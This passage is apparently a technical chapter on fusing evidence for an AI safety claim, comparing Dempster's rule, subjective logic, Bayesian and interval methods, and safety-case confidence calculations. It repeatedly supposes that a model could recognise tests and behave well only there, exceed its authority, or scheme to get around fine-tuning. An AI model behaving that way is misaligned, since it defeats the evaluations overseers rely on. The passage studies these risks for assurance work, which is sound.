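Discarding repeated support prevents double counting, but loses information if the sources are only partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures this loss in artificial puzzles where the correct probability is known. Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each give three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation between reports from the same source varies from 0, where each report is independent evidence, to 1, where the second and third reports are copies of the first.

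The second column shows how many independent reports would give as much evidence as three agreeing reports from the same source. The other columns show each method's average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports | Count all reports | Count each source's first report | Count each source's majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
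| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only the first report is worse than counting every report when the correlation is 0.3, but better when it is 0.6. Taking each source's majority works better than either method at both correlations, because it uses all the reports to decide what each source supports.

The researchers then gave 2,976 puzzles to four commercial language models, with and without an instruction to count only each source's first report. The prompts stated the reliability and the correlation. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly correct probabilities. With it, they followed it every time, which increased their error by 0.044 when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted, treating three copies as about 2.9 independent reports. The instruction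 reduced its error by 0.030 for copies and increased it by the same amount for independent reports. GPT-6 Luna usually stayed close to the starting probability and rarely followed the instruction, but adding the instruction still reduced its error on independent reports by 0.014.

A developer who uses a language model to summarise evaluations should check whether it double counts before telling it to count each source once, because that instruction can make a good summary worse. The developer also rarely knows the correlation between two tests. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words in an exploratory follow-up, the number of puzzles on which Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer fell from 998 out of 998 to 319.

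### Modelling the shared link

The developer can keep Test B and model what the two tests have in common. Suppose both depend on a shared link, which holds if M behaves in tests as it would at work and the tests do not both omit the same risky kind of task. The developer estimates that the link holds with probability 0.7.

Test A's total mass on S is still 0.60, so the rest of its evidence must be sound with probability 0.60/0.7 = 0.857. For Test B, this probability is 0.50/0.7 = 0.714. If the shared link holds and these remaining doubts are independent, at least one test is sound with probability 1 − 0.143 × 0.286 = 0.959. If the link fails, neither test is informative, so the belief in S before Test C is 0.7 × 0.959 = 0.671.

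| Treatment of A and B | Belief in S before C | S after C | U after C | Ignorance after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.136 |
| One shared link with probability 0.7 | 0.671 | 0.380 | 0.434 | 0.186 |
| Cautious rule | 0.60 | 0.310 | 0.483 | 0.207 |

Changing the assumption about dependence reverses the conclusion. The independent calculation favours S and the other two favour U, although the three results and the mass the developer gives each test are unchanged.

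We can calculate where the verdict changes. For a shared link with probability $\lambda$, the belief in S before Test C is

$$0.60+0.50-\frac{0.60\times0.50}{\lambda}=1.1-\frac{0.3}{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is 0.80, as for independent tests, and at $\lambda=0.6$ it is 0.60, as under the cautious rule. Because Test C puts 0.70 on U, S stays ahead only if the belief in S before Test C is above 0.70, which requires $\lambda$ to be above 0.75. If the tests share only the carry-over assumption, which an expert earlier gave a probability of 0.80, S keeps a narrow lead of 0.442 to 0.391. The developer would have trouble defending a choice between $\lambda=0.70$ and $\lambda=0.80$, so these results don't settle whether S or U has more support.

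More clean tests of the same kind wouldn't settle it either. The table shows the belief in S after several tests that each have a mass of 0.60, before Test C is included.

| Clean tests | If independent | With the shared link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.686 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | just under 0.700 |

The belief cannot exceed 0.7, because every test is uninformative if the shared link fails. Even unlimited clean tests would only bring S level with U after Test C, at about 0.41 each.

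Combining the three results also lowers the probability that the shared link holds, from 0.70 to 0.43, because Test C contradicts the cases in which the link holds and A or B is sound. Checking the link directly, for example by comparing M's behaviour on the same tasks in the simulation and in a small monitored release, would help more than another clean test. If two tests share a judge or elicitation team, replacing the judge or team for one of them may be easier than estimating how much the two results overlap.

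### Fusing subjective opinions

For combining evidence in subjective logic, Herd and colleagues recommend *cumulative fusion* when the sources are independent and *averaging fusion* when they are dependent. Both are easiest to understand in terms of counts of evidence. Cumulative fusion adds the counts, and averaging fusion takes their mean. With the usual prior weight of 2, Test A's opinion is equivalent to three successes, Test B's to two successes, and Test C's to about 4.7 failures. The table shows A and B combined in each way, with Test C then added by cumulative fusion.

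| Fusion of A and B | Successes | Belief in S before C | Belief after C | Disbelief after C | Uncertainty after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 5 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.400 | 0.171 |
| Averaging | 2.5 | 0.556 | 0.273 | 0.509 | 0.218 |

The choice of operator also reverses the conclusion in this example. Cumulative fusion gives a lower belief than Dempster's rule even before Test C, because adding counts reduces uncertainty more slowly than multiplying the two amounts of ignorance.

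Including test B in the average lowers the belief in S from 0.60 to 0.556, even though B was clean, because B is a weaker test than A. That would make more sense if A and B were two analysts' opinions of the same test, since a less confident second opinion might be a reason to moderate the first. For two clean tests that share a link, the shared-link model is better because the belief in S never falls when M passes another test.

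### Pooling experts who judged the same evidence

Logarithmic pooling is meant for people who have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently. It multiplies their probabilities after raising each to a power, then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p(\theta)\propto\prod_i p_i(\theta)^{w_i},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $p_i(\theta)$ is expert $i$'s probability for answer $\theta$ and $w_i$ is that expert's weight. Suppose two reviewers read the same report on Test A, and one gives its link a probability of 0.5 while the other gives it 0.7. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.604, which lies between their estimates because the second reviewer has added an interpretation but no new evidence.

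Lohn applies the same method, logarithmic pooling, to masses. His two hypothetical experts' masses on catastrophe, after discounting for reliability, are 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling gives 0.052, whereas Dempster's rule gave 0.078 because it treated the experts as independent sources. Pooling is unsuitable for Model M's test results, because Test A puts no mass on U and Test C puts none on S. Multiplying their masses would leave zero on both answers and put everything on ignorance.

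Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging partly because of its *external Bayesianity*. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) defines this as the property that a group reaches the same result whether it pools its opinions before or after updating them on new evidence. Lohn incorrectly says it means that the order of combining experts doesn't matter.

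Suppose two experts give S probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and then see a result that is four times as likely if S is true as if it is false.

| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Simple average | 0.683 | 0.650 |

Lohn's definition wouldn't distinguish between the two methods. He compares two routes, one that pools experts A and B before adding C, and one that pools A with C and B with C before combining the results. With equal weights at each step, C ends up with half the total weight on both routes, so a simple average also gives the same answer on both. But if the group starts with B and C and adds A last, A gets half the weight, which generally changes the answer under either method. To avoid this, the group has to keep track of the original weights or pool everyone at once.

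Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, logarithmic pooling is the only formula with this property. His proof assumes that the experts agree on how likely the new evidence would be under each hypothesis. If two reviewers disagree about how strongly Test C counts against S, that assumption fails, and the order of pooling and updating could still matter.

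## Bayesian and interval-probability alternatives

So far, the developer has combined Tests A, B and C without saying how probable S was before any testing. A Bayesian analysis requires this *prior* probability and uses it to calculate the probability that S is true given the test results.

### The three tests as a Bayesian model

The model has a variable for everything uncertain. One variable represents whether S or U is true. Each test has a variable for whether it is sound, meaning that its link holds and it could have distinguished S from U. Any cause that several tests share also has a variable. Given the test results, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of all these variables at once.

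The developer can reuse the earlier masses as the probabilities that the tests are sound: 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.70 for C. Suppose an unsound test would have given the result we saw whether S or U is true. A clean result on Test A then has a probability of 1 if S is true and 0.40 if U is true, because under U the result is clean only when the test is unsound. The likelihood ratio for S is therefore 1/0.40 = 2.5 for Test A and, by the same reasoning, 1/0.50 = 2 for Test B. Test C's violation has a probability of 0.30 if S is true and 1 if U is true, so its ratio is 0.3.

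If the tests are independent, their ratios multiply. Starting from even odds,

$$1\times2.5\times2\times0.3=1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 0.60. The results also change the probabilities of the links. The probability that Test A is sound drops from 0.60 to 0.36, because the test can't be sound if U is true.

Suppose that Tests A and B depend on the shared link with probability 0.7. If U is true, both tests come out clean with probability 0.33, compared with 0.20 for independent tests. Their joint ratio drops from 5 to about 3, and the probability of S drops from 0.60 to 0.48. As with Dempster's rule, the assumption about dependence determines whether S or U is more probable.

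### Why Dempster's rule gives the same ratio

For independent tests, Dempster's rule gave S a plausibility of 0.682 and U a plausibility of 0.455. Their ratio is also 1.5. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, explains why. The plausibility of a single answer acts as a likelihood, and Dempster's rule multiplies these plausibilities before it rescales them:

$$Pl(S)\propto1\times1\times0.30=0.30,\qquad Pl(U)\propto0.40\times0.50\times1=0.20$$

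These are the same numbers as in the Bayesian calculation. Dividing both by 0.44, the mass that is not in conflict, gives 0.682 and 0.455 and leaves the ratio unchanged. In general, a test that puts mass $p$ on a claim and the rest on ignorance has a likelihood ratio of $1/(1-p)$.

The developer can also treat the prior as a fourth source, with all its mass on single answers. Dempster's rule then gives exactly the Bayesian probability, whatever the prior. Pearl therefore asks why anyone needs belief functions if multiplying likelihoods gives the same result. Cobb and Shenoy convert a belief function into probabilities by rescaling the plausibilities to sum to one, and they argue that this is the correct conversion. It gives S a probability of 0.60, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives 0.61.

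### What an unsound test would have reported

The ratio of 2.5 for Test A assumes that an unsound version of the test always gives a clean result. This assumption can matter a great deal, but a mass function cannot represent it.

| How often an unsound Test A is clean | Likelihood ratio | Probability of S from a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
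| Half of the time | 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| One time in ten | 16 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Assuming that only one in ten comparable agents would satisfy S, subjective logic gave an expected probability of 0.64 after Test A. The Bayesian model gives the same figure only if an unsound test comes back clean one time in ten. But if the main worry is that M recognises tests and behaves well in them, an unsound test will nearly always come back clean, and the Bayesian model's figure of 0.22 is the better answer. It is this low because, when most comparable agents are unsafe, a clean result is quite likely to come from a test that missed something. It is far below the belief of 0.60, so a belief is not always a lower bound on the probability.

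The same problem affects an example in Lohn's brief. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, and Lohn says the probability of his guilt must be higher than 80%, though we can't tell how much higher. Suppose there are six equally likely suspects. If an unreliable witness names one at random, the probability is 83%, which is consistent with Lohn's claim. But if an unreliable witness has a grudge and always names Mustard, the probability is only 50%. A test that M recognises is like the witness with a grudge, because we know in advance what result it will give when it is unreliable.

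### Changing the prior

The table shows how the prior affects the probability of S after all three tests.

| Prior probability of S | A and B independent | A and B share a link with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In this range, the prior matters much more than the results. If the developer has no good reason to prefer one row, choosing 0.5 and reporting 0.60 would hide most of the uncertainty.

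Interval methods keep all the rows by using a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that the analyst considers compatible with what is known. The analyst updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and reports the lowest and highest results. With priors from 0.1 to 0.9 and independent tests, the probability of S is between 0.14 and 0.93. The tests would need a combined likelihood ratio above 9, rather than the actual 1.5, to make S more probable than U for every prior in the set.

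Data can narrow a credal set quickly when they directly measure the quantity of interest. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, give the example of a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. Their set of priors amounts to adding one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails, so the estimated chance of heads is between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. (They print 31% to 38%, which doesn't match their formula.) After 30 heads in 100 flips, the range would be only 30% to 32%.

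A credal set can also be too wide to learn from. If it includes every prior from 0 to 1, the posteriors still range from 0 to 1 after any number of tests that don't settle the question, because these tests can't change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Dempster's rule avoids this. It starts from complete ignorance and gives S a belief of 0.545 and a plausibility of 0.682. But if we read these as limits on the probability of S, they correspond to priors between 0.44 and 0.59, which nobody chose or defended.

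### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability, requires experts to state only one or two beliefs about a failure rate. It then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the developer is 50% confident that M oversteps in no more than 1 in 1,000 tempting tasks, and will say nothing else. The developer wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 100. The worst prior puts half its probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other half just above 1 in 100, where a bad model is hardest to catch. After 500 clean tasks, the confidence in the claim is

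$$\frac{0.5\times0.999^{500}}{0.5\times0.999^{500}+0.5\times0.99^{500}}\approx0.99$$

The developer would therefore have 99% confidence in the claim even with this prior. If the claim is instead that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts half its probability exactly at the threshold and half barely above it. No realistic test can tell these rates apart, so the confidence stays at 50% even after a million clean tasks.

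The developer can make progress by defending a different belief, for example 30% confidence that M never oversteps in such tasks. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts the other 70% on overstepping rates just above 1 in 1,000. Confidence in the claim is then 41% after 500 clean tasks and 98% after 5,000. This shows which belief the conclusion depends on, though someone still has to justify the 30%. The calculation covers only tempting tasks in the test, so the developer still needs to link the result to S.

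### Inferring a common trait from many benchmarks

With results from many benchmarks and many models, an analyst can fit a *latent-variable model*, which explains the results by one or more hidden traits. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook borrows such a model from educational testing. Each AI model has a robustness $\theta$, and each attack has a strength $\beta$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply it separates robust models from weak ones. The probability that the AI model resists the attack is

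$$P(\text{resist})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta)}}$$

With a discrimination of 1, a model with a robustness of 2 resists an attack of strength 0 about 88% of the time and one of strength 3 about 27% of the time. Accounting for attack strength lets an analyst compare models that faced different attacks, which raw success rates don't allow. The analyst can also add a second trait for ordinary ability and estimate from the data how closely it is related to robustness.

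But the fitted trait is whatever makes scores rise and fall together across models. In safety benchmarks, that could be restraint, general ability, a habit of refusing, or skill at recognising tests. If every benchmark rewards test recognition, adding more will measure that skill more precisely and may make the common trait look better established. Stewart and colleagues' HarmBench results also suggest that one score is not always enough, since separate scores predicted refusals better.

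Even a trait that reflects restraint would not be enough to determine S. Its scale is relative to the models and attacks in the data, so a robustness of 2 does not correspond to any particular violation rate in deployment. Estimating how robustness relates to violation rate requires deployment data, and M might still not follow the estimated relationship.

### Hierarchies and the gap between test and deployment

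A *hierarchical model* estimates several related rates together. It treats each one as a draw from a common distribution and uses the data to estimate that distribution as well. Kinds of task with few results then borrow information from kinds with many, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. If the average violation rate across kinds is $r$ and the pooling is worth $\nu$ tasks, the estimate for a kind with $x$ violations in $N$ tasks is

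$$\frac{x+\nu r}{N+\nu}$$

Suppose 480 of Test A's tasks involve files and 20 involve passwords that M could misuse, and M commits no violations on any of them. With a uniform prior and no pooling, the estimated violation rate for passwords is 1/22, or 4.5%. Pooling toward an average rate of 0.2%, with a weight equal to 100 tasks, lowers the estimate to 0.2/120, or 0.17%. Almost all of that reduction comes from the assumption that M treats passwords much as it treats files. If M's behavior with passwords is unrelated to its behavior with files, 4.5% is the more defensible estimate.

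The gap between test and deployment can be part of the same model. A *discrepancy term* $\delta$ represents how far the deployment rate differs from the test rate. On a logarithmic scale,

$$\log_{10}(\text{deployment rate})=\log_{10}(\text{test rate})+\delta$$

If M typically oversteps ten times less often in ordinary work than in tempting tasks, $\delta$ is centred on −1. Its spread represents how unsure the developer is about that factor of ten. The table shows the probability of S, assuming that every test rate was equally likely beforehand and that $\delta$ is normally distributed.

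| Standard deviation of the discrepancy | 500 clean tasks | 5,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (exactly ten times lower) | 0.993 | >0.999 |
| A factor of about 3 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| A factor of 10 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A spread of possible discrepancies between test and deployment rates is more informative than a link that either holds or fails, because a small discrepancy does less harm than a large one. The developer could estimate the spread from earlier agents whose rates are both known, if there are enough of them.

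The form of the discrepancy also matters. In this version, the deployment rate is always a multiple of the test rate, so enough clean tasks will make S almost certain. That near-certainty would be wrong if M oversteps only in long tasks and the test contains none. The developer can add a separate term for untested tasks, equal to their share of real use times their violation rate. If they make up 5% of use, S can hold only if their violation rate is below 1 in 50.

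### A study with language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a hierarchical model with interval priors, called HIP-LLM, to estimate the reliability of language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, under a stated mix of tasks, which software engineers call the *operational profile*. HIP-LLM pools related kinds of task, such as two kinds of coding, but treats coding and reasoning as independent. It combines the estimates according to how often each kind of task occurs. The researchers let the prior's parameters vary over intervals, rather than choosing a single prior, and reported the lowest and highest resulting curves.

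They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, with a fresh session for each task. They had no usage data, so they weighted the benchmarks by size, which gave coding 15% and reading 85%. They chose these weights for demonstration and do not recommend them for real assessments.

The weights mattered more for some models than for others. GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading benchmark, BoolQ, and 55% on the other, RACE-H. If RACE-H's share of reading tasks rises from 10% to 90%, the expected success rate drops from 87% to 59%. For Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, it drops only from 89% to 85%.

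The GPT-4o result needs checking because the discussion of RACE-H ranks GPT-4o second among the four models, but the table of scores puts it last. The researchers also report that every model has an 80% to 87% chance of success on the next task, but GPT-4o's scores and their weights give about 68%.

Reliability falls quickly over a run of tasks. A model that succeeds on 85% of tasks has about a 20% chance of completing ten in a row.

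The researchers also compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods in simulations with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct usage weights, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. The other methods gave estimates of 57.5% to 58.0%. HIP-LLM's range missed the true value because it reflects only uncertainty about the prior. Its 90% interval, which also allows for sampling error, ran from 54.5% to 61.0% and included the true value. In the simulations with ten times as many tasks, two of HIP-LLM's ranges lie outside its 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those results are unreliable.

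The prior moved the estimate by less than one percentage point in the smaller simulations, but by almost 80 points for Model M. The simulations had many direct observations of a common event, while the developer has three indirect results about a rare one. HIP-LLM would not solve this problem, because it assumes independent tasks in fresh sessions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explicitly exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools.

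### Probability of proof or probability of truth

Pearl objects that belief measures proof, not truth. An engineer repairing a circuit, for example, wants to know which component is probably faulty, even if nobody can prove it. In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a message to other researchers, Pearl (1999) accepts that it is sometimes right to ask about proof. A teacher who hates working on Tuesdays may ask how likely the timetable is to force them to teach that day. A regulator who requires a demonstration of safety asks a similar question.

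For other decisions, belief can give strange results. In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is one half, but his belief that he will win is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees it. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief might therefore pay to hear Mary's answer, even though it doesn't change their chance of winning.

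Dempster's rule can also remove ignorance without good reason. In the three prisoners puzzle, suppose we don't know how the guard chooses whom to name when both Bob and Carl will go free. After the guard names Carl, Art's risk of execution could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, but Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2.

Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning*, found a similar problem with a die. One sensor reports that half of a large number of throws were even. Another watches different throws and reports that half were above three. Dempster's rule gives a two a probability of exactly 1/4, but a fair die, which lands on two with probability 1/6, would also produce both reports. Fung and Chong's Bayesian model, which uses probabilities for every possible bias, kept all the biases that fit the reports. They attribute the failure to using Dempster's rule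 on evidence that isn't distinct, since both sensors watched the same die.

Pearl's criticism of how Dempster-Shafer theory handles if-then rules applies to links. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that M is safe if its users are mostly programmers, and 70% sure if they are not. Confidence that M is safe should then be at least 70%, whoever the users are. In Dempster-Shafer theory, such if-then rules are commonly encoded as "either the condition is false or M is safe". Combining the two with Dempster's rule gives a belief of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 that M is safe. Conditional deduction in subjective logic avoids this by averaging over the two cases.

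Defenders of belief functions have several replies. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, rejects the idea that belief and plausibility enclose an unknown probability. His model doesn't assume that any probability for the target exists, and he says that people who make that assumption should use upper and lower probabilities instead. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) keeps belief functions but drops Dempster's rule, and claims that most of Pearl's criticism no longer applies after this change. The most practical reply is that Bayesians often have to invent their priors.

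Smets also answers Isaac Levi's objection that Dempster's method of updating leaves the original probabilities unchanged when new information should affect them. In Smets's example, an officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard a post. The first always goes to post 1 or 2, the second to any of three posts, and the third to post 1. A spy sees that post 2 is empty. A Bayesian might think the second soldier is more likely to have been picked than the first, because he had more places to go. Smets replies that nobody has given probabilities for how the soldiers choose, so the spy should keep the original probability of 1/3 for each soldier. The spy's belief that post 1 is occupied is then 2/3.

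For Test A, however, we often know something about what an unsound test would report. If M behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a clean result should make us doubt the test more, and keeping its original probability of 0.60 would ignore this information.

The example of model M partly supports both sides. If the developer has a track record showing that one in ten comparable agents satisfied S, that record and the three tests together give S a probability of 0.14. A belief of 0.545 would then badly mislead anyone who read it as the chance that M is safe. Dempster's rule can correct this if the developer includes the track record as a fourth source. Without a track record, no evidence supports a prior of 0.5, and the defenders are right to distrust the resulting probability of 0.60.

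But even without a prior, the method still depends on link probabilities, which are judgements too. If the probability that Test A is sound could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the belief in S after all three tests would range from 0.41 to 0.73, and the Bayesian probability from an even prior would range from 0.50 to 0.75. With the original link probabilities and independent tests, the three results together favour S over U by a factor of only 1.5 under both methods, which is weak evidence for releasing M.

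## Carrying confidence up to the main claim of a safety case

The calculations so far concern S, but M could satisfy S and still be unfit for release. For example, it might stay within its authority but write insecure code or help a customer write malware. Developers can combine S with claims about these other risks in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims or on test results. To work out how confident to be in the main claim, the developer has to know how the sub-claims support it.

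### All needed, or alternatives

Suppose the main claim of M's safety case is that releasing M poses no unacceptable risk to customers or the public. The developer supports this claim with S and two other sub-claims, whose numbers are also invented for this example.

| Sub-claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| S: M rarely exceeds its authority | 0.545 | 0.682 |
| M's code seldom contains serious security flaws | 0.80 | 1 |
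| M does not write working malware for users who ask | 0.70 | 1 |

The main claim needs all three. If the evidence for each is independent, the belief that all of them are true is the product of the separate beliefs:

$$Bel(\text{all})=\prod_i Bel_i=0.545\times0.80\times0.70\approx0.31$$

The plausibilities multiply too, which gives 0.68.

Other sub-claims are alternatives, and one of them is enough. For example, M's permission system might block a dangerous command, or a human reviewer might stop it. The main claim then lacks support only if every alternative lacks support:

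$$Bel(\text{at least one})=1-\prod_i(1-Bel_i)$$

With beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5 in the two safeguards, the belief that at least one works is 0.80. This is the same arithmetic as for combining Tests A and B, the two independent supports for S.

Using this formula for the three sub-claims in the table would give 0.97 instead of 0.31. It would let secure code make up for writing malware, a mistake that is easy to make by accident. Suppose the developer treats each set of tests as evidence on the single question "is M safe?", puts the beliefs from the table on "safe" and the evidence against S on "unsafe", and applies Dempster's rule. The result is a belief of 0.96 that M is safe, although the belief in S, which M's safety requires, is only 0.545. A simple check for this mistake is that confidence in a claim can't be higher than confidence in any sub-claim it requires.

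### A cyber-misuse argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) carried out such a calculation for part of an argument that a frontier AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They started from a published template for the argument and applied Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed as a more rigorous form of existing practice for building safety cases. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to make each step of the argument logically valid if they can, and to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument, before they assign any numbers.

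The part they studied claims that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The company revises its safety case within five more days.
- The company takes the model offline within one day after that.

Each sub-claim has its own evidence and an assumption that connects that evidence to the sub-claim, such as that a successful drill is representative of a real emergency. Another assumption is that there is no delay between the steps. The main claim depends on all seven components.

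One way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them, which assumes that they are independent. The other is the *sum of doubts*. The doubt about a component is one minus its probability, and the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the doubts:

$$P(\text{claim})\;\ge\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)$$

This limit holds however the components are related, although Barrett and colleagues say it assumes independence. For M's three sub-claims, the doubts add up to 0.955, so the lower limit is 0.045, compared with 0.31 for independent evidence.

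The product of the illustrative probabilities for the cyber argument was about 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the lower limit on overall confidence was 0. Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident the developer would have to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% overall. Either method gives about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. At 90% each, the product would be 48%. A full safety case has many more components, and with 100 of them, each would need about 99.95%.

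Such confidence would be hard to justify. If the developer estimated a link probability by adding one success and one failure to the count of past cases, the estimate would reach 99.3% only after about 140 cases without a failure. Some components are also predictions about people, such as whether executives will shut down a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether any practical method can reach the confidence required for catastrophic harms.

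They also doubt the methods. The same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown, so all three could fail together. Every added claim also lowers the score, so a more thorough argument tends to score lower. This second objection is only partly fair, because if the added claim was necessary all along, the earlier score was too high. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising the score by hand to reward a more careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

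The developer can also put the probability inside the claim, as in S, which sets a threshold of 1 in 1,000. This weakens the claim and so allows more confidence in it, but the developer then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Choosing the calculation for each step

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because the results are always very low near the top of an argument and hardly depend on its structure. Their new method uses a different calculation for each way that sub-claims can support a claim. The table applies these calculations to sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

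| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
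| Each supports the whole claim, complete overlap | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim, independent | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt about the main claim is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a factor of 150, so the choice of row can easily matter more than the evidence.

For the cyber argument, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the third row because the company can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. They take the confidence in the three steps to be 48%, 81% and 56%, and read each figure as conditional on the success of the earlier steps. The product, 22%, is then exact and no longer requires the steps to be independent. So the new method confirms the low figure in this case.

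The weighted average needs more care. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and the developer is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that each part is under control. The average is 90.5%, which is right if only one of these circumstances will arise and the weights are their probabilities. But over six months M will meet every kind of task. If the main claim is that *all* the hazards are under control, all three sub-claims must be true, and the product of the three confidence levels is only 68%.

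### Language models as a panel of estimators

All these methods need a probability for each component at the bottom of the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried to get these probabilities from language models using a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the experts and told them to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

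The panel first forecast 100 questions that had already been resolved. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning they were closer to how often the events actually happened. This is encouraging, especially as the human forecasters could use more recent information. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, for example by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happen. This concern is relevant here because the panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus.

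The panel then estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to prove justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have little incentive to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the worry that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. If we took these estimates at face value and treated the defeaters as independent, the chance that none of the eight is justified would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters by improving the system or the argument, so this figure applies to the template as it stands, not to a finished safety case.

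When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, each estimate varied by only four to seven percentage points. They see this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, and it is, but all 50 experts are the same model, so an error in that model would show up in every run. Even Kohli's nine judges, which came from seven families, were worth only about two independent judges. There is also no record of outcomes for questions like these, so nobody can check the panel's estimates the way they could check its answers to the forecasting questions. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts to the panel.

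### Belief functions for a whole argument

Other researchers use Dempster-Shafer theory to represent ignorance explicitly throughout a safety case. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) assigns each element of the argument a confidence $g$, which is the belief in it, and treats the rest of its mass as ignorance. If a claim has one support, its confidence is found by ordinary discounting, which multiplies the support's confidence by $p$, the confidence in the inference.

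For two alternative supports, B and C, with inference confidences $p$ and $q$, the formula is

$$g(A)=1-\bigl(1-p\,g(B)\bigr)\bigl(1-q\,g(C)\bigr)$$

In their example, a system is fit for use if tests are conclusive or a formal proof has succeeded. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 in the supports and 0.9 and 0.7 in the inferences, the confidence that the system is fit for use is 0.857. They also vary each input from 0 to 1. Changing $g(B)$ affects the result most, moving it between 0.49 and 0.95, so B is the best place to look for more evidence if both supports are equally easy to improve.

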